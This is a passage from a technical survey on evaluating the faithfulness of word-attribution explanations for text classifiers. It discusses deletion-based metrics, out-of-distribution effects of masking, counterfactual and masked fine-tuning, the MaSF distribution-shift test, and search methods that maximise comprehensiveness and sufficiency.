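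Their own objection is about what determines a model's output on an unfamiliar input. In their example, a BERT model learns to classify the sentiment of single words from a sentiment dictionary. Removing the word leaves only a mask token, so every attribution depends on the model's output for an input that never occurred in the training data. That output must come largely from the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and from the model's prior. The prior is roughly the set of tendencies that the model's design, pretraining and settings give it before it sees the task's data.

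Suppose two such models, trained with different seeds, give the same output for every word in the dictionary, including a positive-class probability of 0.95 for "great". For a lone mask token, the first gives 0.90 and the second 0.20 (all figures are invented). The leave-one-out score of "great" is then 0.05 in the first model and 0.75 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

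Hase and colleagues call such scores socially misaligned. The term comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, who use it for explanations that convey information differently from how people assume. They had in mind models that select their own evidence, like those in ERASER. The encoder in such a model may predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of words. For one such model trained on IMDB reviews, a second network that received only the positions of the selected words was 69% accurate, compared with 50% by chance.

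According to Hase and colleagues, people expect an attribution to reflect how the model has learned to treat words as evidence, not the random seed. The same expectation applies to deletion scores, but these may rank one attribution above another because of initial weights that training never corrected.

A model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can change its attributions. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes classifiers that matched an original model wherever the data lie but behaved differently elsewhere, and had drastically different marginal Shapley values. Those differences in behaviour were deliberate, whereas a change of random seed would produce them by accident. For text, *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) reports that classifiers with identical predictions but different initial weights received different attribution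 rankings.

The second finding also shows a weakness in the argument. If one seed leads the newsgroup classifier to rely on "Posting" and another leads it to rely on "Host", faithful attributions for the two classifiers must differ. More accurately, the seed should affect an attribution only through what the model learned, and different rankings alone do not show whether this is the case. The claim about what people expect is also open to question, since Hase and colleagues argue for it without surveying anyone.

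### Comparing five ways to remove a word

If a model's response to an unfamiliar input is partly arbitrary, the replacement function should disturb the model as little as possible. Hase and colleagues compared the five functions described above, from plain deletion to words that a language model fills in. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with ten seeds each on 10,000 examples from SNLI and from SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured how much accuracy fell. The researchers chose the tokens in the same way for every function, so they attribute differences in accuracy to the functions.

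Blocked attention and the mask token disturbed the models least. With BERT, the better of the two beat the third-best function by up to 1.61 points on SNLI and 2.42 on SST-2. With RoBERTa, the margins were up to 5.48 points on SNLI and 4.72 on SST-2. Zero vectors did up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens with BERT on SST-2. Hase and colleagues recommend blocked attention or mask tokens for explaining an ordinary model.

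Filling the gaps with a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best function, even though it produces the most natural texts. Part of the difference may come from the number of masks. For the other four functions, Hase and colleagues masked each text in ten random ways and took the majority prediction, but filling gaps was so slow that they used only one random mask per text. With 80% of the tokens removed, the probability that a given word is still visible in at least one of ten masked copies is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. The other functions therefore had an advantage unrelated to how they replaced the tokens.

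Accuracy is also an imperfect indicator of whether an input is in distribution. If a language model replaces "routine" with "solid", the review still reads naturally but now contains evidence for the wrong class, so accuracy can fall. Conversely, a model can be accurate on very strange inputs, such as the question reduced to "did". Accuracy also does not measure confidence. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.95 to 0.55 in a two-class task, accuracy does not change, but a deletion score changes by 0.40.

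Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use a different indicator, which compares how often a model predicts each class. If $p_c$ is the share of intact inputs that it assigns to class $c$ and $q_c$ the share of altered inputs, the missingness bias is

$$\sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The measure is zero when the two sets of shares are equal, so it detects a general lean towards one class but not errors that cancel out across the dataset. In one of their examples, an image classifier recognised a brain tumour in an intact scan but predicted "healthy" once irrelevant regions were blacked out, although the tumour was still visible. Neither indicator directly tests whether inputs are in distribution, and Madsen and colleagues note that Hase and colleagues did not run such a test.

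### Training on shortened copies

Hase and colleagues found that changing the training helped far more than changing the replacement function. Their method, counterfactual training, takes its name from the altered inputs, which they call counterfactuals. (*Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses the same name for a different method, which teaches models plausible and actionable explanations.) It changes each training step as follows:

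1. Take a batch of ordinary texts with their labels.
2. For each text, draw the share of tokens to keep from 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and pick that many tokens at random.
3. Make a copy of the text in which the replacement function hides all the other tokens.
4. Give the copy the same label as the original, and train on the originals and copies together.

The label can be kept even when the deciding word is hidden. A negative review's copy may show only "an intermittently pleasing", which the model is trained to label negative, but the same fragment, or one like it, can also come from positive reviews. Hase and colleagues point out that the best a model can do is give each label the probability that the visible words justify. If 70% of such fragments came from positive reviews, the best output would be 0.70 for the positive class. The hidden tokens are chosen at random, so the choice contains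 no clue to the label, unlike the masks in Recursive ROAR.

Test accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. The largest drop was on Evidence Inference, from 58.81% to 57.35%, and accuracy on FEVER rose very slightly. These figures come from the best seed for each dataset, and the differences are within the reported uncertainty.

The gain on shortened texts was much larger. With BERT on SNLI, Hase and colleagues found that counterfactual training improved robustness to removed tokens by up to 22.9 points. It also made the replacement functions almost interchangeable. The only significant difference they reported was 2.23 points, between blocked attention and zero vectors with 80% of the tokens removed. They did not train with language-model replacements because it would have been too slow. Familiarity with fragments accounts for only part of the 22.9 points, because training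 on them also teaches a model to use whatever input remains, as it did for the image networks that Hooker and colleagues retrained.

The training texts don't quite match the test texts either. The altered training copies keep at most half of their tokens, which suits sufficiency, but comprehensiveness keeps 50%, 80%, 90% or 95%. Most comprehensiveness inputs fall between the fragments and the whole texts used in training. Later work closed this gap by masking at variable rates. The training copies also hide random tokens, whereas a deletion test hides tokens that an attribution selected. Hase and colleagues briefly tried training on real explanations, in one case only during the last epoch. This took a lot of computation, the explanations changed as the weights changed, and the resulting scores were sometimes close to those of ordinary models. They suspect that the models trained on explanations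 were less robust.

Others arrived at much the same training. Jacovi and Goldberg had already given their classifier randomly selected words during fine-tuning, so that it could handle both whole texts and rationales. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, used it for models that predict the next word, and Hase and colleagues call their solution equivalent. Their aim, which they call compatibility, was a model whose output $f$ for an incomplete context $y_S$ approximates the true probability of the next word given only the visible words:

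$$f(y_t \mid y_S) \approx p(y_t \mid y_S)$$

GPT-2 does not have this property by default. When the only word it could see was "the", in any position but the first, its top prediction for the next word was another "the". Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on complete contexts half the time. The other half of the time, they chose a number at random, picked that many words from the context, and hid the rest from attention. Choosing the number first matters for long texts. If every subset of a 1,024-token text were equally likely, 99% of the subsets drawn would contain between 464 and 560 tokens, and the model would almost never see a short fragment.

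After fine-tuning, GPT-2 no longer repeated "the" in this way, and its predictions on complete contexts did not get worse. Vafa and colleagues then looked for the fewest context words that would still give the model's original prediction. Their method starts with almost no context and repeatedly adds the word that most raises the probability of that prediction. On a set of sentences with a known clue and a distractor, it needed an average of 13.1 words before fine-tuning and 7.1 afterwards. The other six methods also needed fewer words after fine-tuning, but the ranking of the seven methods stayed the same.

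### Searching for the best-scoring words

Hase and colleagues next compared attribution methods with methods that search for a good rationale directly. The simplest, random search, draws sets of tokens at random, computes the score of each, and keeps the best. Their own method, Parallel Local Search (PLS), looks near sets that have already done well. For sufficiency with $k$ tokens kept, it works as follows:

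1. Start ten runs, each from a random set of $k$ tokens.
2. In each run, swap a kept token for a hidden one, and continue swapping until the set is one that no run has tried.
3. Run the model on the new set, and move to it only if its score is better than the current one.
4. Stop after 100 sets per run and return the best set found.

Each method could use up to 1,000 forward and backward passes combined, though plain gradients needed only two. On the 500 shortest SST-2 texts, Hase and colleagues could also try every possible set. PLS matched the best possible sufficiency on these texts, and its comprehensiveness was 56.28 percentage points of probability, compared with a best possible 56.29.

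Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. This is weaker evidence against LIME than it may seem, because random search tests each set of words with the same score later used to evaluate it, while LIME estimates each word's contribution and combines the highest-scored words without testing the combination. On short texts, random search also comes close to testing every possible set. An SNLI example has about 24 tokens, so keeping 5% means keeping two, and there are only 276 possible pairs.

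LIME did better on comprehensiveness, where it beat random search on three of five datasets with ordinary models and on four of five after counterfactual training. This is probably because a random set of words from a long document seldom includes all the evidence that must be removed, and ranking individual words helps to find it. The results also depend on the search budget. When Hase and colleagues limited searches to 250 runs per cut-off, search methods beat LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons and lost in 8.

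Hase and colleagues discuss an objection from De Cao and colleagues, who imagine a model that counts whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search could return a single 8 as the explanation because that digit alone preserves the answer, even though the model counted all the 8s and 1s. Hase and colleagues reply that the fault lies with the objective rather than the search, and that anyone who wants to find the digits the model used should formalise that as the objective and search for them. This is a fair defence of searching, but it implies that a perfect sufficiency score doesn't identify the tokens a model used.

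### How the scores change

For the main comparison, Hase and colleagues trained ten ordinary BERT models and ten with counterfactual training on each dataset, using blocked attention as the replacement function. They scored explanations for 500 test texts per dataset. In the four datasets that pair a question or claim with a document, they removed tokens only from the document. The table gives scores in percentage points for two datasets, first for the ordinary models and then for the counterfactually trained ones. Lower scores are better for sufficiency, and higher scores are better for comprehensiveness. Anchors, another method by Ribeiro and colleagues, searches for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction while the other words vary.

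| Method | SNLI: sufficiency | SNLI: comprehensiveness | BoolQ: sufficiency | BoolQ: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.00 → 27.08 | 82.18 → 75.34 | 2.15 → −1.56 | 52.02 → 36.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 → 32.91 | 34.01 → 43.22 | 20.78 → 9.05 | 16.80 → 12.20 |
| Anchors | 11.93 → 30.96 | 55.72 → 48.86 | 11.98 → 6.07 | 29.87 → 15.46 |
| Random search | −1.54 → 15.38 | 87.36 → 84.63 | −0.58 → −2.51 | 55.78 → 31.62 |
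| PLS | −1.65 → 14.16 | 87.95 → 86.18 | −1.17 → −3.52 | 72.78 → 47.80 |

Random search's comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by as much as 24.16 points on BoolQ. Its sufficiency worsened by 16.92 points on SNLI but changed much less on the other datasets. On ordinary SNLI models, random search had found small sets of words that made the model slightly more confident than the whole text did, much like the fragments Feng and colleagues found. Such sets were harder to find after counterfactual training.

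Vafa and colleagues saw the same kind of overconfidence in an artificial task, in which a model had to predict whether 0 or 1 was more common in a sequence of 17 binary digits. When shown only a few of the digits, models trained on complete sequences were too confident in their predictions, while models trained on incomplete sequences were appropriately unsure.

The order of the methods also changed. On SNLI, Anchors had much better sufficiency than LIME with ordinary models (11.93 against 20.00) but worse sufficiency after counterfactual training (30.96 against 27.08). The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in either case, although Hase and colleagues sometimes ran Anchors with as few as three seeds because it was slow. A researcher choosing between the two methods on this score would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether the models had counterfactual training, which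 lowered accuracy by 0.76 points. LIME and random search also reversed order on BoolQ for comprehensiveness and on Evidence Inference for sufficiency, but those gaps are small compared with their uncertainty.

PLS, however, had the best sufficiency on all five datasets in the main comparison, with both kinds of model. Counterfactual training improved the sufficiency of integrated gradients on all five, though it made some other scores worse.

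### A confound or a different model

Hase and colleagues take the changes as support for their argument. They think words that push an ordinary model's confidence towards 0 or 1 are easier to find when the shortened texts are unfamiliar to the model, so the good scores were partly an artefact. They therefore consider it a mistake to prefer ordinary models because they look "more easily explained".

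But the two columns of scores come from different models, and by the paper's own reasoning, a model trained on shortened texts cannot settle what a drop means in a model that wasn't. Counterfactual training could also legitimately lower comprehensiveness, because a model trained on fragments learns to use other evidence, so removing one set of words does less damage. The comparison does not separate this explanation from a reduced out-of-distribution effect, which would also lower the scores.

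In the newsgroup example, hiding "Posting" sharply lowers the confidence of an ordinary classifier that relies on that word alone. A classifier with counterfactual training was trained on many copies in which "Posting" was hidden and "Host" was not, so it has learned to predict the class from "Host". Hiding "Posting" then changes its confidence little, even if it also relies mainly on "Posting" when both words are visible. Its low comprehensiveness would accurately measure its response to the deletion but would be a poor guide to which words it relies on in the intact post.

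If training succeeds, the model's output for a fragment approximates the probability of each label given the visible words, which is a fact about the data as well as the model. An explanation that is true to the model is then also closer to being true to the data, two aims that Chen and colleagues contrasted, but only because the model has changed. This helps someone who can still choose which model to deploy, but not someone who needs to explain an ordinary model already in use. EVAL-X, which trains a separate model only to score explanations, has a similar limitation.

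Correcting the outputs without changing the network would give better evidence for a confound. Sridhar and colleagues do something close to this by freezing the trained network and adding a single linear layer that turns its raw class scores $z$ into $Wz+b$. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for an altered input matches the network's original prediction for the intact one. A two-class model needs only six new parameters. They tested the method on medical images, tables and texts, including two sets of medical exam questions with Llama-3.1-8B, and report that it often reduced missingness bias at least as much as fine-tuning on altered inputs.

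So at least part of the distortion is a regular shift in the outputs, which a correction can remove without changing how the network processes its input. This supports the view that ordinary deletion scores contain an artefact. However, the same correction applies to every input with a given share of tokens removed, so it can't fix an effect specific to one deletion, such as the review that breaks off after "routine". The evaluation also measured how often each class was predicted, not how faithful the explanations were. Sridhar and colleagues show better sufficiency for LIME only on brain scans, and sufficiency is one of the disputed scores.

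The claim about random seeds could be tested more directly with the design in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026), which is to fine-tune 200 models that differ only in their seed, keep those with similar accuracy, and compare their explanations on texts they all classify the same way. If Hase and colleagues are right, deletion scores for the same text should vary less between seeds after counterfactual training.

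The results published by Hase and colleagues are only weak evidence that counterfactual training reduces the influence of the seed. After counterfactual training, the confidence intervals for comprehensiveness were narrower in 39 of 40 cases (eight methods on five datasets), but those for sufficiency were narrower in only 23. The intervals combine variation between seeds with variation between texts, and most comprehensiveness scores also fell, which would tend to narrow their intervals anyway. Hase and colleagues do not claim that their training removes the influence of the seed completely.

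## Masked fine-tuning with a test for distribution shift

Hase and colleagues trained models on shortened texts but did not test whether such texts were then in distribution. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen and colleagues combine similar training with a statistical test for this. They call the result a faithfulness measurable model, meaning that researchers can measure how faithful a given attribution is by running a deletion test on the model, without training any others. This does not guarantee that a faithful explanation of the model exists.

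### Masking half of each batch

The experiments use RoBERTa, which was pretrained with mask tokens, but this doesn't prepare it for a deletion test. Masked language models are usually pretrained on texts with only 12% or 15% of the tokens masked, while a deletion test can mask all of them. Ordinary fine-tuning then uses no mask tokens, so the model is likely to lose its ability to handle them.

Masked fine-tuning changes each training step as follows:

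1. Take a batch of labelled texts and leave every second text intact.
2. For each of the other texts, draw a masking rate uniformly between 0 and 100%.
3. Replace each token in that text with the mask token, with a probability equal to the rate.
4. Train on the whole batch with the original labels.

Every batch contains both intact and masked text because alternating between intact and masked batches can make training oscillate. Madsen and colleagues choose when to stop training by evaluating the model on two copies of the validation data, one intact and one masked.

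Uniform rates also cover the lightly masked texts that the counterfactual training of Hase and colleagues left out.

### Performance on intact and fully masked texts

Madsen and colleagues tested the method on 16 classification datasets with two sizes of RoBERTa (125 and 355 million parameters) and five random seeds. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning and with training on masked texts only.

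On intact texts, masked fine-tuning did as well as ordinary fine-tuning on average, and slightly better on some tasks. Training on masked texts alone reduced performance and often failed to converge. Masked fine-tuning needed roughly twice as many passes through the data and was unstable with the larger model on two of the bAbI question-answering tasks, in up to three of five runs. The averages leave out runs that did not converge.

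It is harder to say how well a model should do on masked texts, since nobody knows how much evidence is left. The exception is a fully masked text, where only the length remains. A model that has learned to handle fully masked texts should do at least as well on them as a baseline that always predicts the most common class. RoBERTa did worse than this baseline on average after ordinary fine-tuning, but matched it after either kind of training with masks.

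A model can fall below the baseline without behaving erratically. The most common BoolQ answer is correct for 62% of the test questions, so a model that always gives the other answer when the passage is masked would score 38%. That preference would affect every deletion score for the passage, even though it has nothing to do with the evidence.

However, in 11 of the 16 datasets, each example has two texts, and Madsen and colleagues mask only one of them. For those datasets, a score above the baseline is weak evidence. On SNLI, for example, the majority-class baseline is 34%, but RoBERTa scored 71% from the unmasked sentence alone in the Recursive ROAR experiments.

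### How the MaSF test works

Most inputs in a deletion test are only partly masked, and an attribution may select words in a pattern that random masking rarely produces. Madsen and colleagues therefore also examine the model's internal embeddings with a test called MaSF. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) developed the test for image classifiers.

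MaSF starts from the null hypothesis that an input is in distribution. It then computes a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. The version for text works as follows:

1. Run the model on the validation texts, masked in the same way as the training texts. For each layer and each dimension of the embeddings, record the highest value that occurs anywhere in the text.
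2. Do the same for a test text, and find the share of validation texts with a lower value in each dimension. If that share is $P$, the p-value for the dimension is the smaller of $P$ and $1-P$, so unusually high and unusually low values both count.
3. Combine the p-values within each layer by Simes's method, and compare the result with those for the validation texts to get one p-value per layer.
4. Combine the layers by Fisher's method, and compare again to get one p-value for the text.

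The name stands for the maximum in step 1, then Simes and Fisher. If $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest of $N$ p-values, the two combinations are

$$\text{Simes} = \min_i \frac{N}{i}\,p_{(i)}, \qquad \text{Fisher} = -2\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i$$

Researchers need to combine the results across embedding dimensions because a network has thousands of them. If they tested each dimension separately at the 5% level, hundreds would look abnormal by chance in any ordinary text.

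Simes's method responds to a single very small p-value. For the p-values 0.01, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.45, it gives a combined p-value of 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. Fisher's method adds up evidence, so several moderately small p-values can count for more than one very small one. A higher Fisher value is stronger evidence against the null hypothesis. Three layers with a p-value of 0.10 each give 13.8, while one layer with 0.01 and two with 0.50 give 12.0. To test a whole dataset, Madsen and colleagues apply Simes's method again to the p-values of all its texts.

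### Why passing the test is not proof

MaSF can reject the hypothesis that an input is in distribution but cannot confirm it, because a high p-value means only that the test found no strong evidence of a shift. Haroush and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms, provided that the validation data are independent of the training data, but they give no such limit on how many unusual inputs the test misses. They also warn that adding comparisons in which nothing is unusual can make the combined test less sensitive. The test could therefore miss a masking pattern that disturbs only a few dimensions.

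The test is also lenient because its reference texts combine all masking rates. Suppose an attribution masks 20% of the words in a film review, but the embeddings look like those of a review with 60% masked at random. The review could pass, although its embeddings are unusual for a text with 20% masked.

Madsen and colleagues ran MaSF separately for each attribution method. At the 5% level, the masked datasets passed consistently only after masked fine-tuning, except for BoolQ, which also passed after ordinary fine-tuning. They suspect that BoolQ's training set of 7,542 examples was too small for the model to forget the mask token completely.

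A few datasets, including bAbI-2, failed MaSF when fully masked, even after masked fine-tuning, although performance at that level was good enough to pass the other check. Madsen and colleagues attribute the failures to MaSF, because few of its reference texts are almost completely masked. This is plausible, since if half of the reference texts are unmasked, as in training, only about 2.5% have a masking rate above 95%. MaSF can therefore treat a fully masked text as rare even though the model saw similar texts in training.

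Good performance does not rule out a distribution shift, since a model can reach the baseline by giving the same answer to every masked text. Discounting MaSF when it rejects makes its results less convincing when it doesn't reject. Madsen and colleagues accept that it is impossible to prove that inputs are in-distribution, and they recommend checking with several methods. They note that few suitable ones exist for neural networks.

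### Attributions with and without a sign

The deletion test follows the masking loop of Recursive ROAR but doesn't retrain the model. With the smaller model, evaluating all 16 datasets once took 38 minutes on one GPU, excluding the time to compute the attributions. Leave-one-out attributions for IMDB alone took about 25 hours.

The experiments included signed and absolute versions of several attributions. A signed attribution gives negative scores to words that count against the label. An absolute one drops the minus sign, so a word ranks highly if it has a large effect in either direction.

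The two versions would treat "pleasing" differently in the review "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort", where the word had a leave-one-out score of −0.72. The absolute version would rank it highly and mask it early, which would make the correct negative label easier to predict. The signed version would leave it in place while masking the evidence for the negative label.

The table gives the mean RACU, in percent, for the smaller RoBERTa. RACU measures how far performance falls below random masking, relative to an ideal attribution. The Recursive ROAR columns repeat the earlier scores for comparison.

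| Attribution | SST-2: masked fine-tuning | SST-2: Recursive ROAR | bAbI-2: masked fine-tuning | bAbI-2: Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4 | 26.1 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| Input × gradient, absolute | 23.5 | 18.6 | 92.0 | 48.1 |
| Input × gradient, signed | −12.2 | – | 65.7 | – |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 45.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 42.0 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6 | – | 136.3 | – |
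| Leave-one-out, absolute | 54.9 | – | 96.3 | – |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | – | 136.0 | – |

### Scores above 100%

The ideal attribution in RACU lowers performance to its fully masked level immediately. Masking by a signed attribution can lower performance further, because it removes the evidence for the correct label and leaves the evidence against it.

In the earlier three-level RACU example, performance was 0.70 with a random half of the tokens masked and 0.50 with all of them masked. If an attribution lowered the 0.70 to 0.20, its RACU would be 0.25/0.20, or 125%.

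On SST-2, the signed leave-one-out curve averaged 51.6 percentage points below the random masking curve. The ideal attribution's curve would average about 30 points below random masking. Leave-one-out therefore reduced accuracy to an average of about 21 points below the fully masked level. If that level is close to the majority-class baseline of 51%, the classifier was right only about 30% of the time.

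This result means that the signed scores located the words that support the correct label well enough to reverse many predictions, not that signed leave-one-out is "171% faithful". An absolute attribution could be just as accurate about how much each word matters and still score lower, because it does not record the direction of the effect. Madsen and colleagues leave the reader to decide whether it is fair to compare signed and absolute attributions.

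Removing the sign from attribution scores helped in the original ROAR experiments on images, probably because a retrained network can learn to use features with negative scores. A fixed classifier still treats them as evidence for the wrong class, which would explain why integrated gradients and leave-one-out did better here with the sign.

However, a sign helps only if it is accurate. Signed input times gradient did worse than random masking on SST-2. Madsen and colleagues find this surprising because integrated gradients, a closely related method, did much better.

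The new results also bear on the negative Recursive ROAR scores for SNLI, where two methods did worse than random masking. Madsen and colleagues list the earlier RoBERTa scores next to the absolute versions of their attributions, although the earlier paper's definitions allow negative values. If the earlier experiments did use absolute values, words with large negative attributions cannot explain the negative Recursive ROAR scores.

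### A different order from Recursive ROAR

On SST-2, the three gradient-based methods have the same order under Recursive ROAR and the new test, with integrated gradients first and input times gradient last. On bAbI-2, the gradient is clearly ahead of the other two under Recursive ROAR, and integrated gradients is last. Integrated gradients is first under the new test, but its 95% confidence interval (94.4 to 103.8) overlaps with those of the gradient (93.5 to 103.1) and input times gradient (88.9 to 94.5), so the new test doesn't establish an order.

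The two tests give different orders on five of the eight datasets they both cover. The largest change is on bAbI-3, where the score for integrated gradients rises from −27.9% to 100.9%. RoBERTa had not learned that task reliably in the earlier experiments, so the low score may have had little to do with the attribution method.

All 24 scores available for comparison are higher under the new test. Madsen and colleagues suggest two reasons why gradient-based attributions improved. The label no longer leaks, because the model trains only on random masks. Training on masked texts may also make the model more robust, and studies of image classifiers have linked robustness to better gradients.

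The scores may also be higher because the model cannot learn to use the remaining words without retraining. The same masks may then reduce performance more, even if the attributions are no better. The higher scores are therefore not good evidence that attributions are more faithful for the new model, and Madsen and colleagues call the comparison imperfect.

### What the method cannot compare

Madsen and colleagues claim that masked fine-tuning makes attributions more faithful, but they don't run the deletion test on an ordinary model to compare. By their own argument, that model's scores would be invalid because masked texts would be out of distribution for it. Settling the claim would require a test that does not rely on masking.

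Leave-one-out also has an advantage because it scores words with the same operation the test uses. It masks a word and measures the change in the model's output, and the deletion test then masks words and measures the change in performance. If the model reacts oddly to masks, both the scores and the test results will reflect it. The test can still show whether the effects of masking single words predict the effect of masking many together.

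Leave-one-out's advantage depends largely on keeping the sign of its scores. With the smaller model, signed leave-one-out beat signed integrated gradients on 15 of the 16 datasets. The absolute version scored below at least one absolute gradient-based attribution on at least eight datasets, though several of the gaps were tiny. Integrated gradients may also have been at a disadvantage because Madsen and colleagues used zero vectors as its baseline, while the model had learned to handle mask tokens.

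Masked fine-tuning also shares the main limitation of counterfactual training, which is that it cannot help to explain an ordinary classifier already in use.

### From classifiers to text generation

Masked fine-tuning builds on a masked language model, but most large language models are trained to predict the next token. Madsen and colleagues suggest that hiding random input tokens during training, without changing the prediction task, could teach these models to handle masks. Vafa and colleagues had already done something similar with GPT-2 by hiding words from its attention. For generated text, Madsen and colleagues propose replacing accuracy with a measure such as ROUGE, which compares an output with a reference text.

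A more direct extension puts the masks into pretraining. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter diffusion language model that generates text by filling in masked positions, several at a time. During training, each block of text is masked at its own rate, drawn uniformly between 0 and 100%, and the model learns to restore the hidden tokens. Partly masked text is therefore normal input for the model from the start. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

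For input attributions, Steerling-8B uses integrated gradients with the mask token as the baseline. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues argue that training gives this token the meaning "no information at this position", and that the path from the mask to the actual word consists of states the model was trained on. The second claim holds only for the two ends of the path, because the points in between are blends of the two embeddings, which the masking procedure never produces.

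The model also learns to guess the hidden word from its context, so the mask is less neutral than "no information" suggests. A deletion test with this mask could therefore underestimate the importance of predictable words, as tests with natural replacements can.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues define faithfulness by two conditions. The model must have been trained on the kind of intervention used, and the attribution must predict the intervention's effects within a set tolerance. Masking during pretraining addresses the first condition. The second requires comparing the attribution scores with the changes that masking causes. None of the four interpretability metrics for Steerling-8B includes this comparison for input tokens, because they all measure the human-readable concepts the model uses internally.

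## Raising the scores without better explanations

Training on masked texts changes the model so that its deletion scores are easier to trust. Researchers can also examine the scores themselves by raising them on purpose and checking whether the explanations get better. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, the obvious way to explain a prediction is to search for the explanation that scores best. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why researchers instead design attributions on other grounds and then test them on these metrics.

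### Searching for the best order of words

Some metrics can be maximized without a search. One checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted class. Another checks whether the attribution ranks words in the same order as the drops in the model's output for that class when each word is removed alone. Leave-one-out gets the best possible result on both because it uses those drops as its scores.

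Zhou and Shah aim at a harder target, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. They remove the words of a text one at a time, most important first, and separately build the text up from nothing in the same order. Let $f$ be the probability of the predicted class, $x_l^+$ the text that contains only the $l$ top-ranked words, and $x_l^-$ the text without them. For a text of $L$ words, the difference between the two scores is

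$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x_l^+) - f(x_l^-)\big]$$

The probability for the intact text appears in both scores and cancels in the subtraction. The first and last terms of the sum also cancel, since one is the probability for the empty text minus that for the full text and the other is the reverse. $\Delta$ therefore depends only on the model's output for incomplete sentences.

Only the order of the words matters, but a sentence of 19 words has more than $10^{17}$ orders. Zhou and Shah use beam search, much as Edin and colleagues later did to find the limits of each score:

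1. Try each word as the most important one, compute its term of the sum, and keep the $B$ best words.
2. Extend each kept order with every word it does not yet contain, and add the new term to its running total.
3. Keep the $B$ orders with the highest totals, and return to step 2 until every word has a rank.
4. Take the best complete order. Shift its scores up or down so that, as far as possible, words that count against the prediction have negative values.

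They tested the search on a public RoBERTa sentiment classifier, using sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and $B=100$. Sufficiency has its original sign here, so lower is better. SHAP estimates Shapley values.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
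| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search is also fast. With $B=1$ it took 0.38 seconds, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME, and still reached a comprehensiveness of 0.717. Zhou and Shah conclude that anyone who accepts these two metrics as measures of quality has no reason to use any other method.

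### Checks for overfitting

The standard worry is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise it. Zhou and Shah checked for this problem in several ways and report that their findings "largely dispel every concern".

They first scored the explanations on other metrics. When words were removed in the beam search order, the predicted class changed after 25.2% of them were gone on average, compared with 28.1% for LIME. But this metric also relies on deleting words, so the same artefacts would improve the scores.

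They also added random noise to the rankings. If a word mattered only in one particular fragment, a small change in order should ruin its score. The scores from beam search fell slightly faster than the others on two metrics but stayed the best even with a lot of noise. This is good evidence against that kind of overfitting, but it is little help in detecting a word whose removal confuses the model in most fragments, because such a word would keep its high score when the order changed.

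A third check compared the attributions with human ratings of how positive or negative each word is. LIME agreed best with the ratings, and beam search came second. This agreement is evidence of faithfulness only if the classifier relies on the words that people rate as positive or negative, as Zhou and Shah assume it does.

In the most informative check, they knew which words the classifiers had to use. They gave reviews random labels and added or replaced words according to the label, so that a classifier could do well only by using those words. They changed the reviews of both classes in one variant and of only one class in another. They measured precision, the share of these words that an explanation ranked at the top. Averaged over the six settings, precision was 0.79 for both beam search and LIME, and 0.77 for SHAP. So although beam search clearly beat LIME on $\Delta$, it was no better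 at finding the words the classifier had to use.

Beam search did best when the test resembled the metric. In one test, Zhou and Shah added a telltale sentence to reviews of one class only. Deleting that sentence restored an ordinary review, and beam search had higher precision than LIME (0.92 against 0.84). When reviews of both classes had an added sentence, deleting it did not produce a review of the other class, and beam search did slightly worse than LIME (0.67 against 0.72).

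These results make a fair case that searching gives usable explanations, but they do not answer the out-of-distribution objection. Zhou and Shah deleted words outright. They acknowledge in a footnote that this can produce out-of-distribution inputs, but treat the choice of replacement as a separate question. Since $\Delta$ depends only on incomplete sentences, a search that maximizes it will exploit any odd responses to them along with the real evidence. Searches by Feng and colleagues and by Hase and colleagues had already found fragments that produce such responses, including "did".

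Zhou and Shah's own theory also limits what a high score can prove. They point out that one can turn any attribution method into a metric on which it is unbeatable, for example by scoring explanations on how close they are to LIME's. A top score then means only that an explanation fits the metric's definition of importance. They prefer to test whether explanations help people with practical tasks, such as spotting a spurious correlation. This is sensible, but an unfaithful explanation can still pass such a test. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation whenever its prediction is wrong, would do so.

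### A wrapper that recognises masked text

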